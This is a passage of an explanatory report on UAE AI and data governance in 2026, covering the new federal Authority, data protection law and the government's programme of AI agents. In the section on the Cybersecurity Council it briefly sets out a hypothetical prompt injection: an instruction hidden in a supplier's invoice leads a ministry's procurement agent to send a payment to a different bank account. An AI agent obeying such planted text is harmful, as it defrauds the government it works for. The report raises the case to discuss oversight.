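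The ADGM can impose higher fines, up to $28 million according to Khan and Khan, but it has few public cases. In February 2025, ADGM's *Regulatory Actions* listed two. In June 2023 the commissioner issued a direction to VentureRock Global for violating the security principle. In May 2024 the commissioner fined Okadoc Technologies, which runs a platform for booking medical appointments, $20,000 for violating the rules on individuals' rights. The fine was less than a thousandth of the maximum, and ADGM's *Penalty Notice Issued Under Section 55(1)* gives the reasons for the decision.

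Morgan Lewis' description of both commissioners as active is therefore accurate for inspections and paperwork, but Baker McKenzie's assessment of the DIFC regulator as "moderately active" at the end of 2024 better fits the record of serious cases. Baker McKenzie also noted that the DIFC does not routinely publish its fines, so there may be cases that are not public.

Even so, each zone has an office that companies can consult and that can revise the rules, which the mainland lacks. The DIFC's 2025 amendments raised the maximum fine for breaking the rules on sharing data with public authorities from $10,000 to $50,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*. They also made such sharing easier by no longer requiring a company to satisfy itself that the authority will respect people's rights.

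On 18 June 2026, four days after the Prime Minister approved the federal Authority, the DIFC opened a consultation on its rules for AI systems that process personal data. Waystone's *Regulatory Update June 2026* (2026) reports that the proposals would strengthen the requirements for building safety into such systems, clarify the role of the "autonomous systems officer" and let the Commissioner recognise certification schemes. Mainland companies still had no deadline for reporting data breaches.

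### What lawyers expected from the Authority

The day after the 14 June announcement, Morgan Lewis wrote that the market expected the Authority to finish the implementing regulations and begin enforcing the PDPL in earnest. The firm thought the structural conditions for progress were in place for the first time. It recommended that the Authority build on the experience of the DIFC and the ADGM, which would leave companies that operate in both those zones and the mainland with fewer differences to manage.

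It also raised the concern that AI governance and digital government might crowd out data protection in the Authority's early phase. This is plausible because the AI Office and TDRA's digital government sector bring the Authority staff, projects and a minister's attention, while the UAE Data Office brings a list of powers and a backlog. The public would also be less likely to notice a delay in the regulations than a failure of a digital service.

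Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* was more cautious about the law itself. It said the Authority's practical importance would depend on whether its formal mandate included powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. MENA Startup Digest, by contrast, reported as settled that the Authority would oversee the PDPL and that violations could lead to investigations and penalties.

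Al Tamimi's caution is better founded. The announced mandate covers compliance by federal entities, which the PDPL exempts, so the Authority's claim to enforce the PDPL rests mainly on its having absorbed the UAE Data Office. The PDPL names that office as its regulator, so either the Authority's founding law would have to clearly transfer the office's powers or the PDPL would have to be amended. Otherwise, a company fined by the Authority could challenge the fine by arguing that the wrong body imposed it.

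### The position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known official announcement of implementing regulations, a newly designated regulator or an amendment to the PDPL. The most recent direct evidence is an undated Al Tamimi article, online by August 2026, which states that the regulations had not been issued. Chambers had found the same in November 2025.

The regulations are therefore probably still missing, though this is not officially confirmed. The Cabinet could have approved them in the autumn without much publicity, as happened with the founding law of the National Media Authority. If they had appeared on 5 December 2026, companies would still have until June 2027 to adjust, and the Cabinet could extend this six-month period to December 2027, almost six years after the PDPL came into force.

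## April to June 2026: the plan to move half of government work to AI agents

While the PDPL still lacked implementing regulations, the federal government began a programme that depended heavily on government data. Between 23 April and 14 June 2026, the government set a target of moving half of its work to AI agents, renamed a ministerial council, launched four agents and gave 50 federal entities 90 days to prepare more. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, ran the programme. Al Olama, who would later chair the Authority, led one part of it.

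### The target and the renamed council

On 23 April the Prime Minister announced that half of the federal government's "sectors, services, and operations" would move to agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said AI models could now run a series of actions "without human intervention", and called AI the government's "executive partner". The government was to roll out the change in phases across ministries and federal entities and continuously assess its effects.

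The Prime Minister also said that the government would assess ministers, directors general and whole entities during the two years. The criteria he listed were their ability to adopt the change, their speed, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. These criteria concern adoption rather than accuracy, so a minister has a clearer reason to launch an agent than to hold back one that makes mistakes.

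Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, was to oversee the programme, and Al Gergawi was to chair a taskforce to carry it out. In later statements, Al Gergawi is chairman of the project's "Executive Committee" and then of its "National Committee", which are probably new names for the same taskforce.

Five days later the Prime Minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development and kept Sheikh Mansour as chairman, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reported. In January the council had reviewed the progress of government programmes and discussed initiatives and legislation, according to UAE Cabinet's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Development Council reviews updates* (2026). It kept this work and took on the task of supporting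 the move to "self-executing and self-driving" AI systems, according to Gulf Today (2026). An AI system was due to serve as an advisory member of the council, the Cabinet and the boards of federal entities from January 2026, Nukta reported.

The renaming made agentic AI regular business for the council. By 13 May it was reviewing how ready ministries were to use agents, according to Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* calls the renaming "seemingly a cosmetic change" but argues that it gives the AI programme executive authority at the highest level of government. That overstates the change, since the Cabinet and the Supreme Council both rank higher and the chairman stayed the same.

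### The first four agents

On 18 May the Cabinet approved a framework under which every ministry and federal entity would have a team, led by its minister or head, to oversee the rollout and develop metrics for the results, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. The Cabinet also approved a first package of services for agents to handle, bundled for citizens, residents, businesses and investors, and a plan to train 80,000 employees, the Dubai Media Office reported.

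Two days later, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers and officials, the government launched its first four agents. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes them briefly:

- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services, and speeds up their search for suppliers.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
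- The customer happiness agent finds information for the employees who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

The description does not specify which decisions a person must approve. It presents three of the agents as helping employees, so an official presumably still chooses the supplier or answers the customer. It mentions no employees for the tax agent, whose mistakes could be the most expensive for the public. It also does not specify whether an auditor must confirm each finding before the government demands more tax.

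Officials have since described human control in general terms. At the retreat, Al Gergawi compared an agent to an extra team member who does the tasks an employee assigns. In August, Huda Al Hashimi, the Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs, stated the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

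Al Olama gave the most specific account in October, when he said that the federal government had a "control tower" that records what agents do and how they reach decisions, so that employees and other AI systems can audit them continuously. The Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported this in *عمر العلماء: تقديم 50% من الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي خلال عامين* (2026). Such a log helps auditors find mistakes and trace their causes, but it does not require anyone to approve a decision beforehand. If the tax agent misread a company's accounts, an auditor might notice only after the company had received the bill.

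### The 90-day sprint

The programme moved from the centre of government to the ministries on 10 June, when more than 300 people from 50 federal entities attended a workshop. Each entity had to choose a service or operation and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026). TAG 91.1's *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI* gives the requirement as at least one service or operation.

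The 90 days had three phases. An entity would first explore its work and choose what to convert, then design how the new process should run for its users. In the last phase, "implementation planning", it would define the technical requirements and draw up initial plans. This timetable does not match the promise of a launch, because a ministry that chose to automate checks on suppliers' invoices, for example, could complete all three phases and have a specification but no working agent.

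More than 140 officials and specialists had helped to identify ten priority areas for the government's internal operations, including human resources, procurement, finance, legislative affairs, internal audit, technical support, communications and building maintenance. Most of this is office work that the public never sees, which makes it a cautious place to start. An agent that misfiles a maintenance request does less harm than one that wrongly refuses a residence permit. Legislative affairs and internal audit are more sensitive, because mistakes there can affect the rules or hide other mistakes.

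Participants also discussed how to choose among operations based on how often each happens, how many transactions it handles a year and whom it serves. An operation was more ready for an agent if its procedures were clear and documented and its data was up to date.

Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* reported that ministers, directors general and heads of department were directly accountable for delivery. This fits the assessment the Prime Minister announced in April, although he set out no scores or penalties. Ordinary employees had a more concrete incentive, because Al Gergawi said in May that the government would link AI training to promotions, appointments and performance evaluations.

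The 90 days ended on 8 September. The Ministerial Council met the next day and discussed the results of the project's first phase. According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), that phase had built skills, surveyed and assessed the government's work, and set priorities. Ministries and federal entities had submitted projects, which were to be launched "in the coming phase". The Arabic text in Al Bayan also describes the launches as still to come. Neither version gives the number of entities that had chosen a service, finished a design or started using an agent.

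The sprint's known results are therefore a survey, a set of priorities and a group of proposals. Emarat Al Youm reported that the National Committee had also issued a common guide in August for designing services in which an agent completes a request on a person's behalf. Some ministries may have launched an agent without the council mentioning it, but in June every entity was required to launch one.

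On 22 October the government opened a lab to help entities identify priority services and test agents with users, according to Emarat Al Youm. Choosing a service had been the first task of the sprint, so some entities were probably still choosing one six weeks after the deadline.

### Half of what?

The target has stayed at 50%, but descriptions of what that covers have varied. On 19 June, Al Gergawi announced it as half of federal "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that he had earlier divided it into two targets, each with its own team. In late November, when the government named its first technology partners for FedAI, Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* quoted another version.

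| Date in 2026 | Half of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sectors, services and operations | Dubai Media Office |
| 20 May | Institutional operations, and separately government services | Aletihad |
| 19 June | Operations, procedures and services | Sharjah24 |
| 10 August | Operations, services and tasks | ANI |
| 14 October | Federal government services | Emarat Al Youm |
| 27 November | Sectors, services and processes | Gokulan |

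These units can give very different results. A sector such as health contains many services, and a service may involve dozens of tasks. The government could put one agent in each of half its sectors and leave nearly all of the work unchanged.

Even with a single unit of measurement, a choice remains. Suppose the government runs 100 services that together handle a million transactions a year. Residence permit renewal handles 600,000 of them, and the other 99 services handle about 4,040 each.

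| Services moved to agents | Share of services | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Only permit renewals | 1% | 60% |
| 50 of the smaller services | 50% | About 20% |
| Permit renewals and 49 smaller services | 50% | About 80% |

A government that counts transactions could meet the target by moving one service to AI agents. Counting services instead would let it meet the target while employees still handled four-fifths of the transactions, and ministers who want quick results would then do best to start with small, simple services.

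The government would also have to decide when a service counts as moved. If permit renewals make up 60% of all transactions, and an agent completes only the simplest 30% of renewals and passes the rest to officials, the agent handles 18% of all transactions. An official could still report the full 60% as moved.

The government has not published either count or a list of the services and operations that make up the total, which anyone checking the 50% would need. It has some of the necessary information, since annual transaction numbers were among the criteria discussed in June. The framework of 18 May leaves each entity's team to develop its own metrics, so the government could add up the results only if the teams followed a common rule. Splitting the target between operations and services, as Al Gergawi did in May, would at least avoid counting invoices and residence permits together.

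Counting agents would be easier but less informative, because a count doesn't measure how much of the work they do. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, for example, had about 140 AI assistants in May, and ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, reported 3,000 AI models that support its employees' daily tasks.

The deadline is slightly unclear too. Two years from the announcement would be April 2028, but in October Al Olama spoke of "the next two years", which would allow another six months. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have set a higher target than the rest of the government, 75%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

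Another of the programme's targets is hard to interpret. Al Gergawi said that the team for strategy and governance would improve the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100%, but officials cannot double the share of decisions they get right if it is already above half.

### Shared data and a coordinator

Officials recognised from the start that agents would need records from several agencies. On the day the Prime Minister announced the target, the Cabinet approved a policy under which the government collects data for its services once, and entities then share it securely. A second policy made digital records the official source of core data. In May the government said the project would improve decisions through "integrated federal data", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). Al Olama's part of the programme covered AI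 technologies and data, including procedures for adopting AI assistants and secure infrastructure for the models.

Commentators linked the plan to the Authority. On 14 June, Middle East AI News wrote that the logic of a single coordinating body was "very clear" when 50 entities were building agents at once. It cited research by the business school INSEAD and the technology company Yango that lists fragmented data and weak coordination among the five most persistent barriers to government AI. In September, Al Bayan presented the Authority as part of the institutional structure needed for the new phase.

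The argument about data is stronger than the one about coordination. Al Gergawi's committee already coordinated the programme, and he was still chairing it in October, four months after the Prime Minister approved the Authority. But the committee's job was to carry out the programme, and neither the AI Office nor TDRA had a listed power to make ministries share records with each other.

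## 14 June 2026: the Authority's mandate and legal standing

When the Prime Minister approved the Authority, the 50 federal entities in the agent programme were four days into their 90-day sprint. The Authority's functions cover policy, running data platforms and services, standards for government, and support work such as training. The Arabic statement in Al Bayan includes some functions that the shorter English statement from the Dubai Media Office leaves out. Both are press texts, so they summarise the Authority's powers without defining them.

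### Policy and strategy

The Authority is to propose national policies, legislation and strategies, but it cannot enact laws itself. For example, it could draft a bill requiring every company to label AI-generated images, but companies would have no duty to comply until the Cabinet had backed the bill and the President had signed it. TDRA could already propose legislation on digital government, and the UAE Data Office could do so on data protection. The Authority could draft a single bill covering both subjects and AI.

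The Authority is also tasked with developing and leading the national AI strategy. The AI Office did much of this work for the 2031 strategy, while a separate council with members from all seven emirates oversaw it. Neither statement mentions the council, so the Authority might replace it, answer to it or work alongside it.

The two texts set different economic goals. In English, the Authority is to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, which the UAE Government says was already one of Al Olama's duties as minister. In Arabic, it is to increase AI's contribution. An online supermarket that uses no AI would count towards only the English goal. The Arabic goal is harder to measure. If a hospital used AI to read scans faster, for example, that would count towards the goal, but statisticians would probably record the hospital's output as health care.

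Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the Authority. Dubai has its own target of AED 100 billion a year from digital transformation projects, which Al Tamimi cites, so the national figure could rise mainly because of Dubai's policies.

The Authority is also to align federal and local digital projects. The announcement gives it no power to enforce this, but it could, for example, persuade Sharjah and the federal government to use the same format for business licences, so that an agent in one system can read a licence from the other.

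Neither text lists remote work among the Authority's functions, although the AI Office's full English name includes it. The Arabic text calls that office only the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Al Olama may keep remote work in his ministerial portfolio, or the subject may have lost importance since 2020.

### Data platforms and public services

Most of the operating functions come from TDRA. The most important of these for the agent programme is data sharing. The Authority is to manage government data and ensure its quality, availability and sharing across federal entities. TDRA could connect ministries that had agreed to exchange records, but it had no listed power to require an exchange.

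How much this changes depends on what "manage" and "ensure" turn out to mean in law. If they give the Authority strong powers, it could order the Ministry of Education to open graduates' records to the employment ministry's job service by a set date. If its powers are weak, it could still publish a common data format, arrange talks between the two ministries and report any delay to the Cabinet. The announcement's wording fits either reading, but the policy the Cabinet approved in April, under which the government collects data once and then shares it, suggests strong powers.

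The Arabic text refers to sharing "between entities" without the word "federal", which, read literally, would include the departments of Dubai or Sharjah. However, the constitution does not list data among the federation's powers, so the Authority would probably need an emirate's agreement to obtain its records. The Arabic also requires sharing to follow "advanced governance frameworks", which could include privacy rules. Such rules would matter because the PDPL exempts government data.

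The Authority is also to run and develop national data platforms that use AI to support government decisions. The Government Service Bus, by contrast, handles set queries and leaves the records with the agencies that hold them. An official deciding where to open a clinic needs district-level figures on population, age and how far people travel for treatment. A platform that provides such figures has to combine data from several agencies, and it would be a more valuable target for attackers than any one agency's database.

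Under the announcement, public services are to be "proactive", which means that the government starts a service before anyone applies for it. When a hospital registers a birth, for example, the state could issue the birth certificate and identity card without the parents filling in a form. TDRA ran the portal and login that such services would use, but the ministries remained responsible for the services themselves. In the English version, the Authority is to "oversee" the design and delivery of services. The Arabic is closer to "manage the system" for designing and delivering them, which suggests a more direct role. The Authority might then decide the steps of a new permit service itself instead of reviewing a ministry's plan for it.

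Only the Arabic text includes the development of federal digital infrastructure. That description fits FedNet, TDRA's government network, which suggests that the network is part of the transfer. The Arabic text also calls the TDRA sector that the body comes from "information and digital government", a slightly wider title than the English one.

Another function that appears only in Arabic is to enable the use of data in AI applications "in the various vital sectors". The text neither lists these sectors nor limits them to government. The Authority might eventually help private hospitals or energy companies use public data, but this function covers only access to data, not control over what companies build.

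### Standards and compliance

The Authority is to set standards and guidelines for data and AI management, digital transformation and government services, and to ensure compliance across federal entities. The merged bodies each had part of this role, with TDRA responsible for technical standards, the UAE Data Office for data protection and the AI Office for non-binding principles.

This function could fill a gap in the agent programme, because the descriptions of the first four agents do not specify which decisions a person must approve. The Authority could, for example, require every agent to log its actions and require an official to confirm any refusal of a benefit. It could then check the tax and procurement agents against the same rules.

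The Arabic wording on compliance is stricter than the English, which refers to "ensuring compliance across federal entities" but does not specify what they must comply with. In the Arabic, the Authority sets standards, specifications and work guides and ensures that federal entities comply "with them". Read literally, this would make even a guide compulsory for a ministry, whereas the 2024 AI charter is not compulsory.

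Neither text sets a penalty. The Authority could report a ministry to the Cabinet, as TDRA did. It might also refuse to connect an agent to the shared systems until it met the standard. That would be a more immediate sanction, since an agent is little use without access to records, but the Authority would need clear power to cut off another part of the government.

### Research, training and partnerships

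The support functions include research and development, technical advice, training and international partnerships, and mostly continue the AI Office's work. In the Arabic text, the Authority is to "unify" research and development and give technical advice to federal entities, which suggests a shared team that ministries can call on. The UAE Data Office also had an international role, which was to represent the country in its field.

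In September, for example, the AI Office organised a five-day visit to the United States for more than 50 officials, including chief AI officers from federal and local entities, according to Al Bayan's *50 رئيساً تنفيذياً يستكشفون أحدث تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The programme included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Stanford University. The officials were to study agentic AI and look for partnerships to help their entities adopt it. It was the second such trip abroad for chief AI officers.

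The Authority is to "support" cybersecurity efforts and the management of government information security, so another body presumably leads. It will still have to protect whatever systems it takes over from TDRA.

### Private AI developers

Both texts mention compliance only for federal entities, and neither lists a power to license, inspect or fine private companies that develop or sell AI. Going by the announcement, a mainland start-up that sells software for screening job applicants would not need the Authority's permission, and the Authority could not order it to withdraw a faulty version.

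The National Media Authority's founding law explicitly lets it register and accredit journalists, monitor everything that media outlets publish or broadcast in the country, and propose rules for licensing them, according to UAE Legislation. The government also mentioned licensing and accreditation when it announced the law in UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law Establishing and Organising the National Media* (2025). If the government wanted the AI Authority to license companies, it would have had good reason to say so in June.

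But the comparison is imperfect because the media announcement summarised a finished law, while the June statement came before any known law. The statement's English list of functions is introduced by "include", and the Arabic presents only the "most prominent" ones, so the founding law could still add powers over companies. Morgan Lewis described the Authority as a regulator "structured to engage with the market and not simply control it", but the published wording gives it few means of control.

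Private developers are still subject to other laws. Al Tamimi notes that, without a general AI law, existing rules on cybercrime, criminal offences, civil liability and personal data partly cover AI. A comprehensive revision of the main law on contracts and civil liability was due to take effect on 1 June 2026, two weeks before the announcement, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). A job applicant whom the start-up's software wrongly rejected might have a claim under general liability rules, but could sue only after the harm had occurred.

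According to Chambers, the UAE Data Office's powers under the PDPL include audits and compliance notices. If the Authority inherits these powers, it could act against a developer that trained a chatbot on customers' messages without a legal basis. The powers would not cover dangerous advice from a chatbot whose developer had handled all personal data correctly.

The Authority could also influence companies through government contracts. Al Tamimi expects these contracts to put more emphasis on data safeguards and cybersecurity. If the Authority required every AI agent used by the federal government to keep a log, companies selling agents to ministries would have to build in logging. Companies that sell only to private customers could ignore the requirement, but many that sell to both might prefer to maintain a single version of their product.

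The Authority could propose new legislation to bind those companies too. Al Tamimi thinks the UAE could adopt a comprehensive AI law, regulate particular sectors, issue guidance, set voluntary or mandatory standards, or combine several of these. By October, the UAE had given little public sign of which it would choose. In an opinion article for Al Bayan on 1 October, Nidal Al Tunaiji described legislation dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users as an opportunity for the country rather than something it already had.

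A week later, according to Al Bayan, Al Olama said that the UAE would not "press the brakes" on AI and described the country's position on development as balanced. His remarks leave room for some regulation, but they suggest that a licensing system for AI companies is unlikely to be the chairman's first proposal.

### The chairman and the missing organisation

Al Olama is the only person the government has publicly named to lead the Authority. His Arabic title is رئيساً للهيئة, "head of the Authority". The English version, "chairman", suggests a board of directors, which the Arabic does not mention. The Federal Tax Authority does have a board, and UAE Legislation's *مرسوم اتحادي رقم (18) لسنة 2026 بتعيين مدير عام الهيئة الاتحادية للضرائب* (2026), the decree that appointed its director general, refers to the "chairman of the board of directors".

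Al Olama's position may therefore resemble that of the National Media Authority's chairman, whom the media law makes the body's "supreme authority". The chairman, who has a deputy, approves the body's strategy, internal rules and draft budget. The Cabinet must approve its organisational structure and staff regulations, and can ask the advisory board of trustees to monitor the chairman's performance. A secretary-general runs the daily work, hires employees, signs contracts and represents the body in court. The UAE Accountability Authority checks the accounts.

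A similar structure would let Al Olama set the direction while someone else managed the organisation full time. He also runs the Prime Minister's Office, chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, and has senior posts at the World Government Summit and the Dubai Future Foundation, according to his UAE Cabinet biography. The chamber post could create a conflict of interest if the Authority gained powers over companies, because a business chamber promotes firms that a regulator may have to investigate.

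The Authority has no known director general or secretary-general. Such an appointment would normally leave a public record. For example, the President appointed the tax authority's director general by a decree that gives his name, grade and starting date and provides for its publication in the Official Gazette.

The announcement also does not settle who will be the government's chief information officer, a role that TDRA's director general holds. The officer oversees national digitalisation projects, according to the UAE Government's *Chief Information Officer (CIO)*. If the projects move to the Authority and the role stays at TDRA, TDRA's director general will be responsible for projects that another organisation runs.

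### Approved, but with no known founding law

The Prime Minister certainly gave his approval on 14 June, but that does not by itself mean that the Authority now legally exists or has started work.

Searches of Arabic and English websites and news on 6 December 2026 found no founding decree-law or resolution for the Authority, and no board, director general or budget. The searches could not cover the full indexes of the Official Gazette and the UAE legislation portal, so they cannot rule out an unpublicised law.

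| What a new authority needs | National Media Authority | AI and Data Authority on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Signed on 30 September 2025 | None found |
| Chairman | Appointed by federal decree | Named on 14 June |
| Chief official | Secretary-general, appointed by federal decree | None found |
| Board | Optional board of trustees with three to eight members | None found |
| Budget | Cabinet resolution transfers the old bodies' budgets | None found |
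| Staff | Cabinet decision transfers them | Transfer of "resources" announced, without a date |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | None found |

The media law went unannounced for eleven weeks after the President signed it. With a similar delay, a decree-law signed after the middle of September could still have been unannounced on 6 December. One signed in June would have had to go unannounced for more than twice as long, which is less likely.

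The gazette could show whether a founding law has been issued. The law on the Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence appeared in issue 807 on 15 September 2025, a week after the President signed it, according to UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Regarding the Establishment of the Federal Authority* (2025). The media law appeared in issue 808 on 30 September. If the gazette still comes out about every two weeks, roughly a dozen issues have appeared since the June announcement. Any founding law signed by mid-November should be in one of them.

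Both of those laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Authority might likewise start on 1 January 2027, though this is only a guess from two cases. That date would be convenient if its financial year follows the calendar year, as the media authority's does.

Each of the three merged bodies needs a different legal step. The AI Office has no known founding law, so the Cabinet could probably move it by its own decision. The UAE Data Office was created by a decree-law, which another law has to repeal or amend. TDRA is the most complicated because it will continue as the telecoms regulator. A new law would have to remove digital government from its powers, and someone would have to divide its staff, equipment and contracts. The words "Digital Government" in its name would no longer fit. The media merger was simpler because the media law replaced all three old bodies completely.

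The media law also contains a clause that gives the new body the powers that any other legislation had assigned to the old media council. A similar clause could transfer the UAE Data Office's role under the PDPL without rewriting that law article by article.

Funding is probably a smaller obstacle. The federal budget law for 2026, the UAE Ministry of Finance's *قانون اتحادي رقم 1 لسنة 2026 في شأن ربط الميزانية العامة للاتحاد* (2026), estimated federal revenue at AED 92.4 billion and covered the budgets of independent federal entities. It dates from March, three months before the announcement, so it is unlikely to allocate money to the Authority by name. The Cabinet could instead transfer money already allocated to the merged bodies, as the media law provides.

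News reports differed on whether the Authority already existed. On 14 June, Ata wrote that the UAE "has established" it. Ten days later, Global Government Forum wrote that the government "is to establish" it. The second wording is safer because the public evidence shows an approval and a planned transfer.

There is also no clear sign that the Authority was operating by the autumn. The AI Office organised the September trip to the United States under its own name. Al Bayan's article on the trip gives Al Olama only his ministerial title and does not mention the Authority, and the newspaper's summary of his remarks on 8 October uses the same title. This evidence is limited because officials and journalists often keep using old names during a merger. Still, a working Authority that had absorbed the AI Office would probably have put its own name on a delegation to Google and Microsoft.

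Al Olama can coordinate some of the work without a founding law, because he can direct the AI Office as its minister. But the Authority would need legal personality to hire employees or sign contracts in its own name. TDRA presumably remains responsible for FedNet, the Government Service Bus and the federal share of UAE Pass until a law transfers its digital government powers.

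## June to November 2026: the other bodies that govern AI and data

Al Jundi described the Authority as bringing data, AI and digital government under "a single national umbrella". However, TDRA, the Cybersecurity Council and the national statistics office, three federal bodies with closely related work, stay outside the merger. Each emirate also keeps its own institutions, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai expanded their AI programmes in the same months.

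### TDRA and connected devices

TDRA loses its digital government sector but remains the telecoms regulator. The announcement does not specify who will oversee the Internet of Things, objects such as electricity meters, delivery trackers and heart monitors that collect data and send it over a network. Morgan Lewis notes that TDRA has been the main federal body for both the devices and their data. The firm thinks TDRA might handle connectivity and the Authority might handle data, and expects this to be one of the first questions of jurisdiction the Authority has to settle.

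That division would be hard to apply. TDRA's 2018 policy on connected devices covers both sides, since it requires service providers to register and regulates what they do with the data. For example, the radio signal from a water meter that reports a household's use every hour is a telecoms matter, but the readings show when the family is away. If a fault in the meter's network module exposed those readings, both bodies could investigate, or each could leave the case to the other. The founding law could avoid this by naming one of them as the lead. TDRA presumably keeps responsibility for both sides until a law changes its powers.

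### The Cybersecurity Council

The Cabinet set up the Cybersecurity Council in November 2020 to develop a national cybersecurity strategy and a plan for responding to attacks. The Council probably still leads this work, since the Authority's role is only to support it.

AI agents will make the boundary less clear. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice that makes a ministry's procurement agent send the payment to a different bank account. The Council would have reason to treat this as a cyberattack, and the Authority to ask why the agent could change payment details without an official's approval. The ministry would need findings from both bodies before it restarted the agent.

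### Official statistics and the August 2026 report

The Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre (FCSC) publishes the country's official statistics. It belongs to the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, whose minister, Al Gergawi, runs the agent programme.

In August 2026 the Federal National Council's committee for financial, economic and industrial affairs reported on statistics, open data and competitiveness. According to Emarat Al Youm, the committee found no clear national framework for using AI tools in statistics, which could make it harder to keep data secure. Before anyone adopted such tools, it wanted strict controls on the types of data users may share with them, how the tools process that data and the level of privacy. The UAE ranked first in the Middle East for AI readiness and open data, but the committee still saw gaps compared with advanced countries.

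The Centre replied that national statistical work does not use generative AI, which produces text or images. It added that regulating such tools was outside its remit.

The committee recommended a unified national framework for digital governance. The newspaper's account of this recommendation and the finding behind it does not mention the Authority, which the Prime Minister had approved ten weeks earlier. The committee may have done most of its work before then. The Authority would be an obvious body to write the framework, because its mandate includes data and AI standards for federal entities, including the Centre. But the Federal National Council can only recommend a framework. In December 2024 it had already called for a review of technology and data protection laws so that they would cover AI, according to Aletihad's *FNC adopts recommendations on AI* (2024). Al Olama attended that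 session.

The Centre's reply is hard to reconcile with its own plans. A month earlier, FCSC's *Transformation of the UAE National Statistics System* (2026) had described an "AI-native" data platform in which AI agents check and classify data, look for anomalies and draft commentary. Drafting commentary is a standard use of generative AI. The first phase, "under implementation" in July, covers 380 economic indicators and is meant to bring in data from 28 federal and local entities. Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the platform under a partnership that it dates to 20 January (Presight, 2026).

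Both statements could be true if no agent was yet working on official figures. In that case, the government has limited time to meet the committee's condition that controls come first. The Centre has some safeguards. Its plan leaves methods, approvals and publication to people, and eight national policies cover subjects such as data quality, classification and exchange, though none is specifically about AI.

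The platform also overlaps with the Authority's mandate. The Centre expects to supply the figures that every other ministry's agents will use, while the Authority is to run national data platforms that support government decisions. The Centre lists itself as the platform's owner, the emirates' statistics offices and federal entities as owners of the data, and Presight as the builder, but does not list the Authority. A ministry estimating how many teachers it will need in 2030 might find population figures on two federal platforms. If the figures differed, the Centre would have failed in its aim of producing a single set of "Unified UAE Numbers".

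### Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi has separate bodies for AI strategy and for government services. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as the emirate's ruler, created its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024. The council handles policy on research, infrastructure and investment. The Department of Government Enablement is responsible for digital government and plans to make AI agents part of the workforce, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026).

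On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the emirate's Crown Prince and chairman of its Executive Council, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

The agreement on government services supports the Machine-Readable Government initiative, which the department leads. According to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), the initiative turns policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. The AI then helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against those rules. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The first pilot, with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority,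 covers food imports and was already running in November.

If a company wanted to import cheese with too short a shelf life, for example, the system could flag the date and point to the relevant rule, and an official could then refuse the shipment or ask for a corrected document. This is a clearer division of work than the federal government has published for its tax agent. How well it protects applicants will depend on how much time officials have. The department expects processing times to fall from days to minutes, and an official with a minute for each file may accept whatever the system suggests.

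Abu Dhabi started working with OpenAI before there was a federal standard. Essaid reports that the partnership began early in 2026, months before the Prime Minister approved the Authority. Under a separate five-year agreement, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.

Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If Abu Dhabi's funds took part, the emirate would be both a customer and a part-owner of OpenAI, and might be less willing to adopt a federal standard that favoured another supplier.

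### Dubai

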